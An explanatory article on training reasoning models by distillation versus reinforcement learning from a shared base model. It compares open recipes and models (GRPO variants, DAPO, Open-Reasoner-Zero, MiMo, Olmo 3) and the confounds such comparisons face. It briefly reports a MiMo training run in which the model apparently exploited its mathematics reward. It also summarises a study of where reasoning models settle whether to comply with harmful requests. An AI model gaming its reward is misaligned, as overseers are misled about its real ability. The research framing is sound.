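# Distillation and reinforcement learning compared on one base model, using open training recipes

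## What are distillation and reinforcement learning, and why start both from one base model?

Distillation and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a language model to reason at length before it answers. In distillation, the model imitates solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and training makes the attempts that reach a correct answer more likely. Both methods can turn the same starting model into one that writes pages of working, and the outputs of the two resulting models can look similar. Experiments are needed to determine whether the models' internal workings are also similar, and whether they behave the same way when safety is at stake.

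Distillation and reinforcement learning can both start from a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Pretraining trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for the Chinese company DeepSeek's first reasoning models, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting model is a function $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats.

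A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a reasoning model writes between the question and its final answer, usually inside a pair of tags. It includes calculations, checks, revisions and abandoned approaches. Traces are long, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set in which the average mathematics sample is about 6,100 tokens.

### Distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the tokens of given example responses. For reasoning models, distillation means SFT on traces that a teacher model wrote. In outline, DeepSeek collected prompts and sampled several traces for each from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) taken partway through the training of its large model, R1. It discarded traces that had wrong answers, mixed languages or were hard to read. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained, and the team added about 200,000 on writing,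 factual questions and similar topics. It then trained six smaller models on the combined set for two or three passes.

The loss is next-token cross-entropy, the same as in pretraining but on different text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's response, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. A token to which the student already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training is therefore driven mostly by the tokens the student was unlikely to produce. The student only predicts the next token of the teacher's text and generates no text of its own during training.

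Some forms of distillation train on the teacher's full probability distribution at each token. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out, sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the same target. (Filtering out wrong answers shifts the target a little, towards what the teacher writes when it succeeds. So an answer check often plays a part in distillation too.)

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

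Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own sampled answers, using an automatic check to set the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training models after pretraining. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly used a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a function that returns a fixed positive number if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For a programming problem, it can run tests.

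Tulu 3 used RLVR as a last stage, after supervised and preference training. Zero-RL is RLVR applied directly to a base model, with no supervised reasoning stage before it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case: the team rewarded DeepSeek-V3-Base for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, and nothing else. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (R1 itself, the teacher in the distillation above, had a mixed upbringing, with supervised stages between the reinforcement learning stages.)

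The algorithm behind both DeepSeek models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers, checks them to get rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including the tokens of any mistaken step in a correct answer.

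The grading is relative, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. Its advantage would be about +2.65 if it were the only success in eight, but only +0.38 if seven of the eight succeeded. If all eight answers are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the question has no influence on the update, as Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. This will happen about 92% of the time with a question that the model solves one time in a hundred.

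The advantages enter an objective that the algorithm maximizes, averaged over questions $q$ and sampled answers $o_i$:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability the model now gives answer $i$, divided by the probability it gave that answer when it wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 on a single batch. The last term penalizes drift away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This penalty only weakly constrained R1-Zero to stay close to its base model, because the coefficient $\beta$ was 0.001 and the team replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Later variants of GRPO change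 several of these parts.

### What separates the methods by construction

On-policy data is training text sampled from the model in training. Text from another model, or from an earlier fixed set, is off-policy. Distillation on a teacher's traces is off-policy, while RLVR is on-policy or nearly so, since the model can change slightly while it trains on a batch of its answers. Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. If a distilled student makes a mistake its teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, and such errors can compound over thousands of tokens. RLVR trains the model on its own attempts, with a reward that depends only on the final result.

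Distillation also gives a denser training signal than RLVR. A 6,100-token trace gives the student 6,100 targets. For RLVR with a binary reward, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information at no more than one bit per sampled answer, so at most eight bits for a group of eight. The group in the example above, with a quarter of its answers correct, carries about 6.5 bits. The ratio of targets to bits, about a thousand to one, surely overstates distillation's advantage. The same paper notes that SFT cannot distinguish the useful tokens in a demonstration from the incidental ones and has to absorb both. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that different tokens can push the weights in nearly the same direction, so a count of supervised tokens can substantially overstate how much there is to learn from a trace.

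A teacher's trace may also use a theorem or trick that is new to the student, which the student can learn along with the habit of checking its work. In RLVR, the model receives only questions and a verdict on each answer, so everything else has to come from its own attempts. Kim and colleagues call the usual comparison of the two methods "apples-to-oranges" because a teacher passes on both reasoning patterns and domain knowledge, and a difference between a distilled model and an RL-trained one may come from either.

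These properties don't always occur together. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and a teacher grades every token, so the student trains on its own text but receives a dense signal from outside. The method is now common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families trained partly this way. Below, "distillation" without the qualifier "on-policy" means off-policy distillation.

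### Measuring what training changed

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity in GRPO's penalty term, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere, and it depends on their order. If $P$ gives two tokens probabilities of 50% and 50%, and $Q$ gives them 90% and 10%, then $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is about 0.51 and $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is about 0.37. The order also matters in training. Cross-entropy on a teacher's unfiltered samples minimizes the divergence from teacher to student, which penalizes the student for giving low probability to text the teacher is likely to produce. GRPO's penalty uses the divergence from the trained model to the reference, which penalizes the trained model for producing text that is improbable under the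 reference.

KL divergence compares outputs. To look inside, researchers use activations, the lists of numbers (often several thousand per token) that each layer of the network passes to the next. Single numbers in these lists rarely mean anything a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ in more readable terms:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e\, x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z$$

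The encoder $W_e$ scores $x$ against a large dictionary of candidate features, TopK keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder $W_d$ approximates $x$ from the remaining scores. Researchers then guess what a feature stands for by reading the passages on which it is active. A crosscoder does this for two or more models at once with one shared dictionary. Each model has its own decoder, so if only one of two models uses a feature, that feature's decoder vector is long for that model and short for the other. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) expresses this comparison as a ratio.

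A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to induce a behaviour. They usually compute it by averaging the activations over texts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over texts that don't. If adding the vector makes the behaviour appear, the direction plausibly helps cause it. The complementary test is to remove the direction from the activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses steering vectors to induce reasoning steps in base models.

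### Why the base has to match

In early 2025, DeepSeek's six R1-Distill models were an obvious choice for anyone who wanted to study the inside of a reasoning model. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, which makes it hard for most laboratories to work with. The distilled models have between 1.5 and 70 billion, their weights are public, and DeepSeek explicitly offered them as a resource for understanding the mechanisms of long reasoning. Many studies have used them, including *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), which traces how the models' answers depend on their reasoning. But DeepSeek trained the six with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. They learned to imitate R1, which was shaped by reinforcement learning, but had no reinforcement learning themselves, whereas frontier reasoning systems go through a great deal of it.

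The natural check is to repeat the experiment on an RL-trained model, but the closest one available tends to differ in everything else too. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point in a trace at which it is settled whether the model will refuse a harmful request. They cut traces off after each sentence, had the model finish ten times from every cut, and looked for where the outcomes stopped varying. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because whether the model refused depended heavily on which trace it wrote.

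In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied or refused. On one prompt about identity theft, the model complied almost fully when it opened by trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime (an average score of 0.98 out of 1 over 15 continuations). It refused every time when it opened by noting that someone was asking how to do it. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which did go through reinforcement learning, the outcome was determined gradually over the trace.

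Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may have taught the smaller model the form of deliberation without its full function, and they warn that safety findings on distilled models may not transfer. That could well be right, but comparing these two models cannot establish it. As they acknowledge, the difference in size alone (8 billion parameters against 20 billion) prevents a clean attribution. Their descriptions of the models show other differences. The distilled model was built from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-OSS-20B has a different pretraining history and a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the network for each token. GPT-OSS-20B was also explicitly trained to reason over written safety policies, including in a supervised stage, while no safety training is on record for the distilled model. Any of these differences might make refusal more gradual,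 and the safety training seems at least as likely a cause as the reinforcement learning.

Comparing a distilled model with an RL-trained model of the same size only partly isolates the effect of the training method. *ReJump* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the RL-trained QwQ-32B and finds more exploration and verification in QwQ-32B, but describes the comparison as "not strictly controlled" because the training data and duration may differ a lot.

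Starting both training conditions from one base model removes differences in pretraining, architecture and size. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and compared the result with the R1-Distill model built on the same base. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares internal features in supervised and RL-trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base.

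A second advantage of a shared base, which matters most for work on internals, is that researchers can measure how far and in which direction each model has moved from the same starting point. There is no reason to expect separately pretrained models to store a concept along the same axis of their activations, so a steering vector from one is generally meaningless in the other. When both models come from one base, they start with identical axes, and researchers can measure how well each kind of training preserves them.

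## Which open models and recipes allow a fair comparison?

A researcher who wants a distilled model and an RL-trained model from the same base can download both, or download one and train the other from an open recipe. What the developers published determines how much the researcher can hold constant. With only the weights, the researcher can match the base and little else. The training data lets the researcher train both models on the same questions, and the code and settings let them rerun the training with one thing changed. Intermediate checkpoints let them compare the models at points where both score equally well or have moved equally far from the base, rather than only where each developer stopped training.

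### Replications of R1-Zero

In early 2025 several teams tried to reproduce R1-Zero on smaller open bases, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 bases of four sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on a pool of about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning questions. The reward was 1 for a match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for format. Instead of GRPO they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. With the settings Hu and colleagues chose, the advantage of the token at position $t$ reduces to

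$$A_t = r - V(s_t)$$

where $r$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction just before that token. (They then rescale the advantages across the batch.) GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while here it varies along the answer. If the critic already expects a reward of 0.9, the next token gets only +0.1 when the answer turns out correct but −0.9 when it turns out wrong.

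At each step the model wrote 64 answers to each of 128 questions, and the team used them to update the model once. The 32B model trained for 1,100 steps, slightly more than one pass through the questions, and then for 100 more on about 13,000 questions that it had answered correctly fewer than four times in 64 attempts. The smaller models skipped this final stage, so the models in the suite differ in training as well as size. Hu and colleagues released the code, settings, data and weights. They also report that around step 680 of one run, reward and answer length both began to climb faster. Researchers can study what changed inside the model at that point by rerunning the training and saving checkpoints before and after it.

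In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO with one set of hyperparameters to ten base models: six Qwen2.5 models, two Mistral models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Each base trained on about 8,000 questions from GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). The team chose an easy, medium or hard set for each base, because training failed when the difficulty didn't suit it. Some of the weaker bases also got simpler prompts. Two models trained from different bases may therefore also differ in their training questions and prompts. The team promises to release code, models and analysis tools after peer review.

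In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the least compute-intensive of these recipes. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, and trained it on the harder MATH questions (levels 3 to 5) for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, is a corrected version of GRPO. The resulting model, Oat-Zero-7B, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. They published the models and the code.

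*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a larger run on Qwen2.5-32B with 17,000 mathematics questions. The team used a language model to rewrite questions with awkward answers so that every answer became an integer, which a program can check reliably. (A question whose answer is $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ might ask for $a+b+c$ instead.) The team released the code and the dataset. Plain GRPO raised the base model's score on AIME 2024 to 30%, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for its own RL run on the same base model. The team's changes to the algorithm raised the score to 50%.

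These results make it hard to treat "RL-trained Qwen2.5-32B" as a single condition. On the same exam, the SimpleRL-Zoo version averages 27% and the DAPO version 50%. If a study uses only one of them as its RL arm, its results will partly reflect that model's training recipe.

### How changes to GRPO can alter behaviour

The GRPO objective given earlier treats each answer as a unit. Implementations usually apply the ratio and the clipping to single tokens and average twice, first over the tokens in an answer and then over the answers in the group. Without the KL penalty, the objective is

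$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_i, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped term from the earlier objective, computed for token $t$ alone, and $m_i$ is its average over the answer.

Liu and colleagues show that dividing by $|o_i|$ biases training. Suppose two of the wrong answers in the earlier group of eight, each with an advantage of −0.58, have 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Each token in the long answer then gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short one gets. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while among correct answers it favours the short ones. A model that often fails can start to write longer wrong answers without reasoning any better.

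Liu and colleagues find a second bias in the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. With groups of eight again, the absolute values of the advantages before that division add up to 1.75 for a question with one success and 4 for a question with four, so the harder question has 44% as much influence as the easier one. After the division, the totals are about 5.3 and 8, and the harder question has 66% as much influence.

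Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") removes both divisions. The advantage becomes $r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$, and the sum over tokens is divided by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. Liu and colleagues tested it against GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Answers grew longer as reward rose under both algorithms, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO stopped that later growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. So some of the lengthening that people have read as a sign of deeper reasoning is probably an artefact of the averaging.

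The same artefact can occur under PPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, and found that all of them divide the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula doesn't. This may partly explain the steady growth in answer length that Hu and colleagues report.

*DAPO* makes four changes to GRPO, and each could affect how the trained model behaves. The first is to the clipping limits. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective does not reward raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. This never restrains a token that already has probability 0.9, since its limit would be 1.08, but a token with probability 0.01 is rewarded only for rising to 0.012. In the team's early runs, the model's entropy (the spread of its next-token probabilities) collapsed, and sampled answers to some questions became nearly identical.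 DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. If a base model backtracks only rarely, a setting like this might determine whether it still backtracks after training.

DAPO also discards questions for which the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong, since these contribute nothing to the update, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Otherwise, each batch would contain fewer useful questions as the model improved. This filtering also shifts training towards questions that are still difficult for the model, so two models given the same question file may train on rather different questions. Harder questions plausibly call for longer answers.

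The third change replaces GRPO's two averages with a single average over all the tokens in the group, so that long answers count in proportion to their length. The DAPO team had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO hardly penalized, and they also wanted the model to learn more from good long answers. Dr. GRPO makes a similar change for different reasons, but it also removes the division by the standard deviation, which DAPO keeps.

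The last change deals with answers that hit the length limit. Treating them all as failures penalizes sound reasoning that was cut off. The team first left such answers out of the loss, then added a graded penalty. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. Above that, the penalty grows linearly to a full point at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The designers' choices therefore partly determine how long a DAPO model's answers are.

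The team added the changes one at a time and measured AIME 2024 accuracy after each. The two changes for overlong answers added six and three points, the new clipping limit added two, the token average added one, and the sampling rule added eight. The order may matter because each gain was measured with the earlier changes in place.

A distilled model's answer length comes largely from its teacher, while an RL-trained model's depends on these details of the loss. A difference in length between the two arms is therefore weak evidence about distillation and RL in general. Average length can be misleading even within one RL run. Zeng and colleagues found that the older Mistral 7B model produced long answers full of incoherent text in mixed languages, and many were cut off at the length limit. It is worth reporting the share of truncated answers and the average length of the finished ones separately,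 as they do.

### Pairing these models with the R1-Distill models

DeepSeek's six distilled models can serve as the distillation arm. They were trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. SimpleRL-Zoo applies reinforcement learning to four of these bases. Oat-Zero-7B shares a base with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and both DAPO and the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model share one with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Despite the similar names, Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B model can't be fairly paired with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, because it started from the general Qwen2.5-7B rather than the mathematical variant.

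The models in each pair share a base model but were trained on different data. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples include writing and factual questions, whereas the RL models were trained on mathematics and, in Open-Reasoner-Zero's case, other reasoning puzzles. DeepSeek released the distilled weights without those samples, so nobody outside the company can retrain a model on a subset that matches the RL data.

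The RL-trained models may also reason much less. In SimpleRL-Zoo, DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200, a large increase for that suite. The mathematics traces in DeepSeek's distillation set are on average about five times as long as those longer answers. The gap is a serious problem for comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, the base of the distilled model whose refusals Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. SimpleRL-Zoo includes an RL-trained model from the same base that could serve as a control, but RL raised its score on a set of 500 MATH problems only from 13.6% to 23.0%. If its refusals differed from the distilled model's, the reason could be that it never learned to reason at length.

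The Qwen2.5-32B pairs seem the most useful of the ready-made ones, because RL produced strong models from that base. But they are better suited to testing whether a finding on a distilled model also holds for an RL-trained one than to explaining why it doesn't.

### MiMo-7B

*MiMo* (2025) describes a family of models that the Chinese company Xiaomi trained from its own base. Xiaomi released four main checkpoints: the base, an SFT model, an RL-Zero model trained directly from the base, and an RL model trained from the SFT model. They form a two-by-two design, with or without SFT and with or without RL, so a researcher can study the effects of distillation and RL separately and test whether RL has the same effect after distillation as it does on the base.

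The SFT and RL-Zero models also score about equally well. They reach 93.0% and 93.6%, respectively, on the MATH problems, 44.3% and 46.3% on AIME 2025, and 52.3% and 49.1% on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark. If their internals differ, that is harder to attribute to a difference in math ability.

The training data is the weak point. The SFT set has about 500,000 samples, some of them proprietary, so outsiders cannot check which questions or teachers were used to train the distilled model. The RL set has 130,000 mathematics and programming problems, also partly proprietary. Xiaomi removed mathematics problems that an SFT version of the model solved more than 90% of the time, and programming problems it solved on every attempt. The remaining problems are therefore tailored to a distilled model and are an odd choice for training one without distillation.

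The RL-Zero model had been trained to imitate a lot of machine-written reasoning before its RL began. In the base model's final pretraining stage, about 10% of the data consisted of synthetic responses to mathematics, programming and writing queries, and Xiaomi generated its synthetic reasoning data with advanced reasoning models. The base model scored 32.9% on AIME 2024 before any RL, compared with 10.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

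During the RL-Zero run, the model mixed languages, and late in training its mathematics scores fluctuated and fell, which Xiaomi attributes to the model exploiting the mathematics reward. RL from the SFT model improved steadily in both domains. With only one run per condition, we can't tell whether an oddity in the RL-Zero checkpoint comes from the RL-Zero method or from this particular run.

Xiaomi's later checkpoint, MiMo-7B-RL-0530, doesn't belong in the two-by-two design because the team had expanded the SFT data to about 6 million samples, switched to a strictly on-policy RL algorithm and raised the length limit from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens.

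### Olmo 3

The most complete material comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of 7B and 32B models. Ai2 published their weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints for the whole training process, including pretraining. Ai2 trained three kinds of model from the 7B base. Think models reason at length, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are made by applying RL directly to the base. In a post also titled *Olmo 3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, a member of the team describes the RL-Zero models as controlled experiments for researchers, and the Think and Instruct recipes as distilled from other language models.

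Think is trained in three stages, and Ai2 released the model from each. The first stage is SFT on about 2.27 million examples. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of the traces for mathematics, programming and following precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 generated those for chat and safety. Roughly 90,000 examples, or 4%, use safety prompts.

The second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. The preferred responses come from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO therefore uses other models' text but doesn't simply train the model to imitate it, so it doesn't belong on either side of a comparison between distillation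 and RL.

The last stage is RL on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. Qwen3 32B scores the chat answers, so this part of the reward is not strictly verifiable.

The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. Ai2 trained separate versions for mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat, and one on a mixture of all four. The mathematics version uses 13,300 questions, after the team removed those the base model solved in all eight attempts. The algorithm has no KL penalty and combines most of the fixes described above: DAPO's higher clipping limit, token average and filtering of uninformative questions, and Dr. GRPO's removal of the standard deviation. As a control, Ettinger and colleagues also trained the base model with random rewards. Its scores on their benchmarks did not improve, which is evidence against contamination,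 a known worry with Qwen base models.

Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT and Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math are the closest pair for comparing distillation with RL. They share a base model, and neither has gone through DPO. The finished Think model is a poor choice for the distilled arm because it has been trained with SFT, DPO and RL. The mixed and general-chat RL-Zero models are less clean RL arms because part of their reward comes from the language-model judge, though they look broader and so closer to the SFT data.

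A good deal still differs between the two models:

- The SFT data covers chat, safety, science and many languages, while the RL-Zero data is all mathematics. A difference in refusals could come entirely from the safety examples.
- The mathematics questions come from different collections. The largest block in the SFT set is about 753,000 examples, which is roughly 47,000 questions with 16 traces each.
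- Ai2 allowed traces of up to 32,000 tokens when it regenerated incomplete SFT examples, but capped answers at 16,000 in RL-Zero training.
- The SFT model learned to put its reasoning inside tags. For RL-Zero, the team used a plain prompt because the base did much better with it.
- The SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates, which matters to anyone measuring how far training moved the weights.

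The base that both models share had also already undergone some distillation. Ai2 included thinking traces in midtraining, the stage between the main pretraining and the long-context stage, to prepare the model for later training. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on two early versions of the base and found that answers did not get longer in the version with too little reasoning data. The RL-Zero models' checking and backtracking therefore depend partly on text the base had already learned to imitate. Researchers can look up that text for Olmo 3, but not for Qwen2.5.

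Since the data is open, a researcher can close several of these gaps with one fairly cheap training run. QwQ-32B could generate traces for the 13,300 RL-Zero mathematics questions, with the same length cap and plain prompt, and SFT on those traces would produce a distilled model from the same base and the same questions. Ai2 has already done the expensive RL training. This looks like the best route to a fair comparison among the options here, though the distilled model would still receive knowledge from its teacher that the RL model would not get.

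Comparing the released Think-DPO and final Think models addresses a different question, namely what RL adds to a model that has already been distilled. This setup is closer to how Ai2 builds its flagship models. Ettinger and colleagues also tried RL directly after SFT, but that model is not in Ai2's table of core releases.

| Models | Base | Training material | Method | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
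| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | 129,000 mathematics and reasoning questions | PPO | Weights, code, settings, data | Hu and colleagues |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten bases from Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek | About 8,000 GSM8K and MATH questions per base | GRPO | Weights, code and analysis tools promised | Zeng and colleagues |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH questions, levels 3 to 5 | Dr. GRPO | Weights, code | Liu and colleagues |
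| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 mathematics questions | GRPO with four changes | Code, data | *DAPO* |
| MiMo-7B SFT, RL-Zero and RL | MiMo-7B-Base | 500,000 SFT samples; 130,000 RL problems | SFT; modified GRPO | Weights | *MiMo* |
| Olmo 3 7B Think-SFT | Olmo 3 7B | 2.27 million examples with traces | SFT | Weights, code, data | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Olmo 3 7B | 13,300 mathematics questions; other sets for other domains | GRPO with DAPO and Dr. GRPO changes | Weights, intermediate checkpoints, code, data | Ettinger and colleagues |

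### Checking the documentation

Even in a release this open, the documents need to be checked against each other. In December 2025 Ai2 added new RL-Zero models for mathematics and programming, trained in longer and more stable runs. Ai2's model card for the mathematics model, Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math, contradicts itself. A table near the top lists the mathematics dataset as the training data, but a later section lists the programming dataset, "which consists of coding queries". The programming model's card has an identical section, so someone probably copied it from there without editing it. A researcher who relied on that section would describe the RL arm as trained on the wrong domain. The training configuration would show which dataset was used.

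The Instruct model is easier to mistake for a control without long-reasoning training. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement presents Instruct, Think and RL-Zero as separate paths from one base, and the table on the model cards puts the 7B base directly above Instruct's SFT stage. According to the technical report, however, Ai2 started Instruct from the Think-SFT checkpoint because this improved its benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues saw no remnants of thinking traces in its answers, but the model had trained on more than two million examples with such traces before it learned to answer briefly. Using it as the control would therefore mean comparing two descendants of the same distilled model.

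## What must be held fixed for the training method to explain a difference?

Two models from one base can differ in many ways besides the training method, and each such difference is a confound if it could produce the result on its own. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* is a careful study but still has several confounds. The team trained both arms itself, from Qwen3-4B-Base and again from Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, so that it could attribute any difference "solely to the training paradigms". But the SFT arm imitated traces from Qwen3-32B, which the RL arm never saw, and used a learning rate 50 times higher. The RL arm wrote eight answers to each question, about 376,000 in all, while the SFT arm trained on at most one trace per question if the team kept only one for each. The 4B models also ended up with different scores on MATH-500, a standard sample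 of 500 problems from MATH, where the RL arm scored 77.0% and the SFT arm 68.4%.

### Confounds and their controls

Distillation and RL need to start from the same base checkpoint, because RL can change two closely related models in opposite ways. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical variant, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote Python code while solving MATH-500 problems, although neither could run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, and was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers, and was right 40% of the time with code and 62% without. Most of the mathematical model's gains from RL came from switching to code, while nearly all of the general model's gains came from switching away from it. A study that distilled one of these models and trained the other with RL might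 attribute this difference to the training method.

Even with the same list of questions, the two arms get different training signals. SFT can learn from any question the teacher solves, while RL learns nothing from one that the base model never solves, so a list of very hard questions would favor distillation. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies a task on which the base model never succeeds. The baseline RL methods stayed at zero on the test set, but mixing in easier examples allowed the model to start learning without any change to the algorithm.

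One control is to sample many answers from the base model, keep the questions it solves sometimes but not always, and use those questions for every arm. The comparison then provides no evidence about harder questions. The exact filter may not matter much. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on their SFT model once with questions filtered by that model's own success rate and once with questions filtered by the stronger DPO model's success rate, and got similar scores.

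**The teacher's knowledge.** Restricting distillation to questions the base model can already solve, as Kim and colleagues did in one experiment, reduces the contribution of the teacher's knowledge but doesn't remove it, because a trace for a solvable question may still contain something new to the base model. One arm of the six-arm design below avoids an outside teacher by distilling traces from the RL arm instead.

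**Updates and compute.** No single measure of training effort is fair to both methods. In the 47,000-problem study, one pass in batches of 128 gives the SFT arm about 370 updates. The RL arm got about 730 if its mini-batches of 64 also count questions. With common optimizers, the learning rate largely sets the size of each step, so a higher rate could have moved the SFT arm much further from the base even with fewer updates. This matters in a study of how far and how early internal features change.

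Matching GPU time is no better, because RL spends most of its compute on generating answers (about 14 times as much as on training, for Olmo 3 Think 7B), and the time this takes depends heavily on the software. Ettinger and colleagues needed 15 days for that run and later repeated it in six days, with similar performance. The GPU time counted for distillation also usually excludes training the teacher. It seems better to save checkpoints throughout both runs, try more than one learning rate for each, and check whether the difference persists across the checkpoints.

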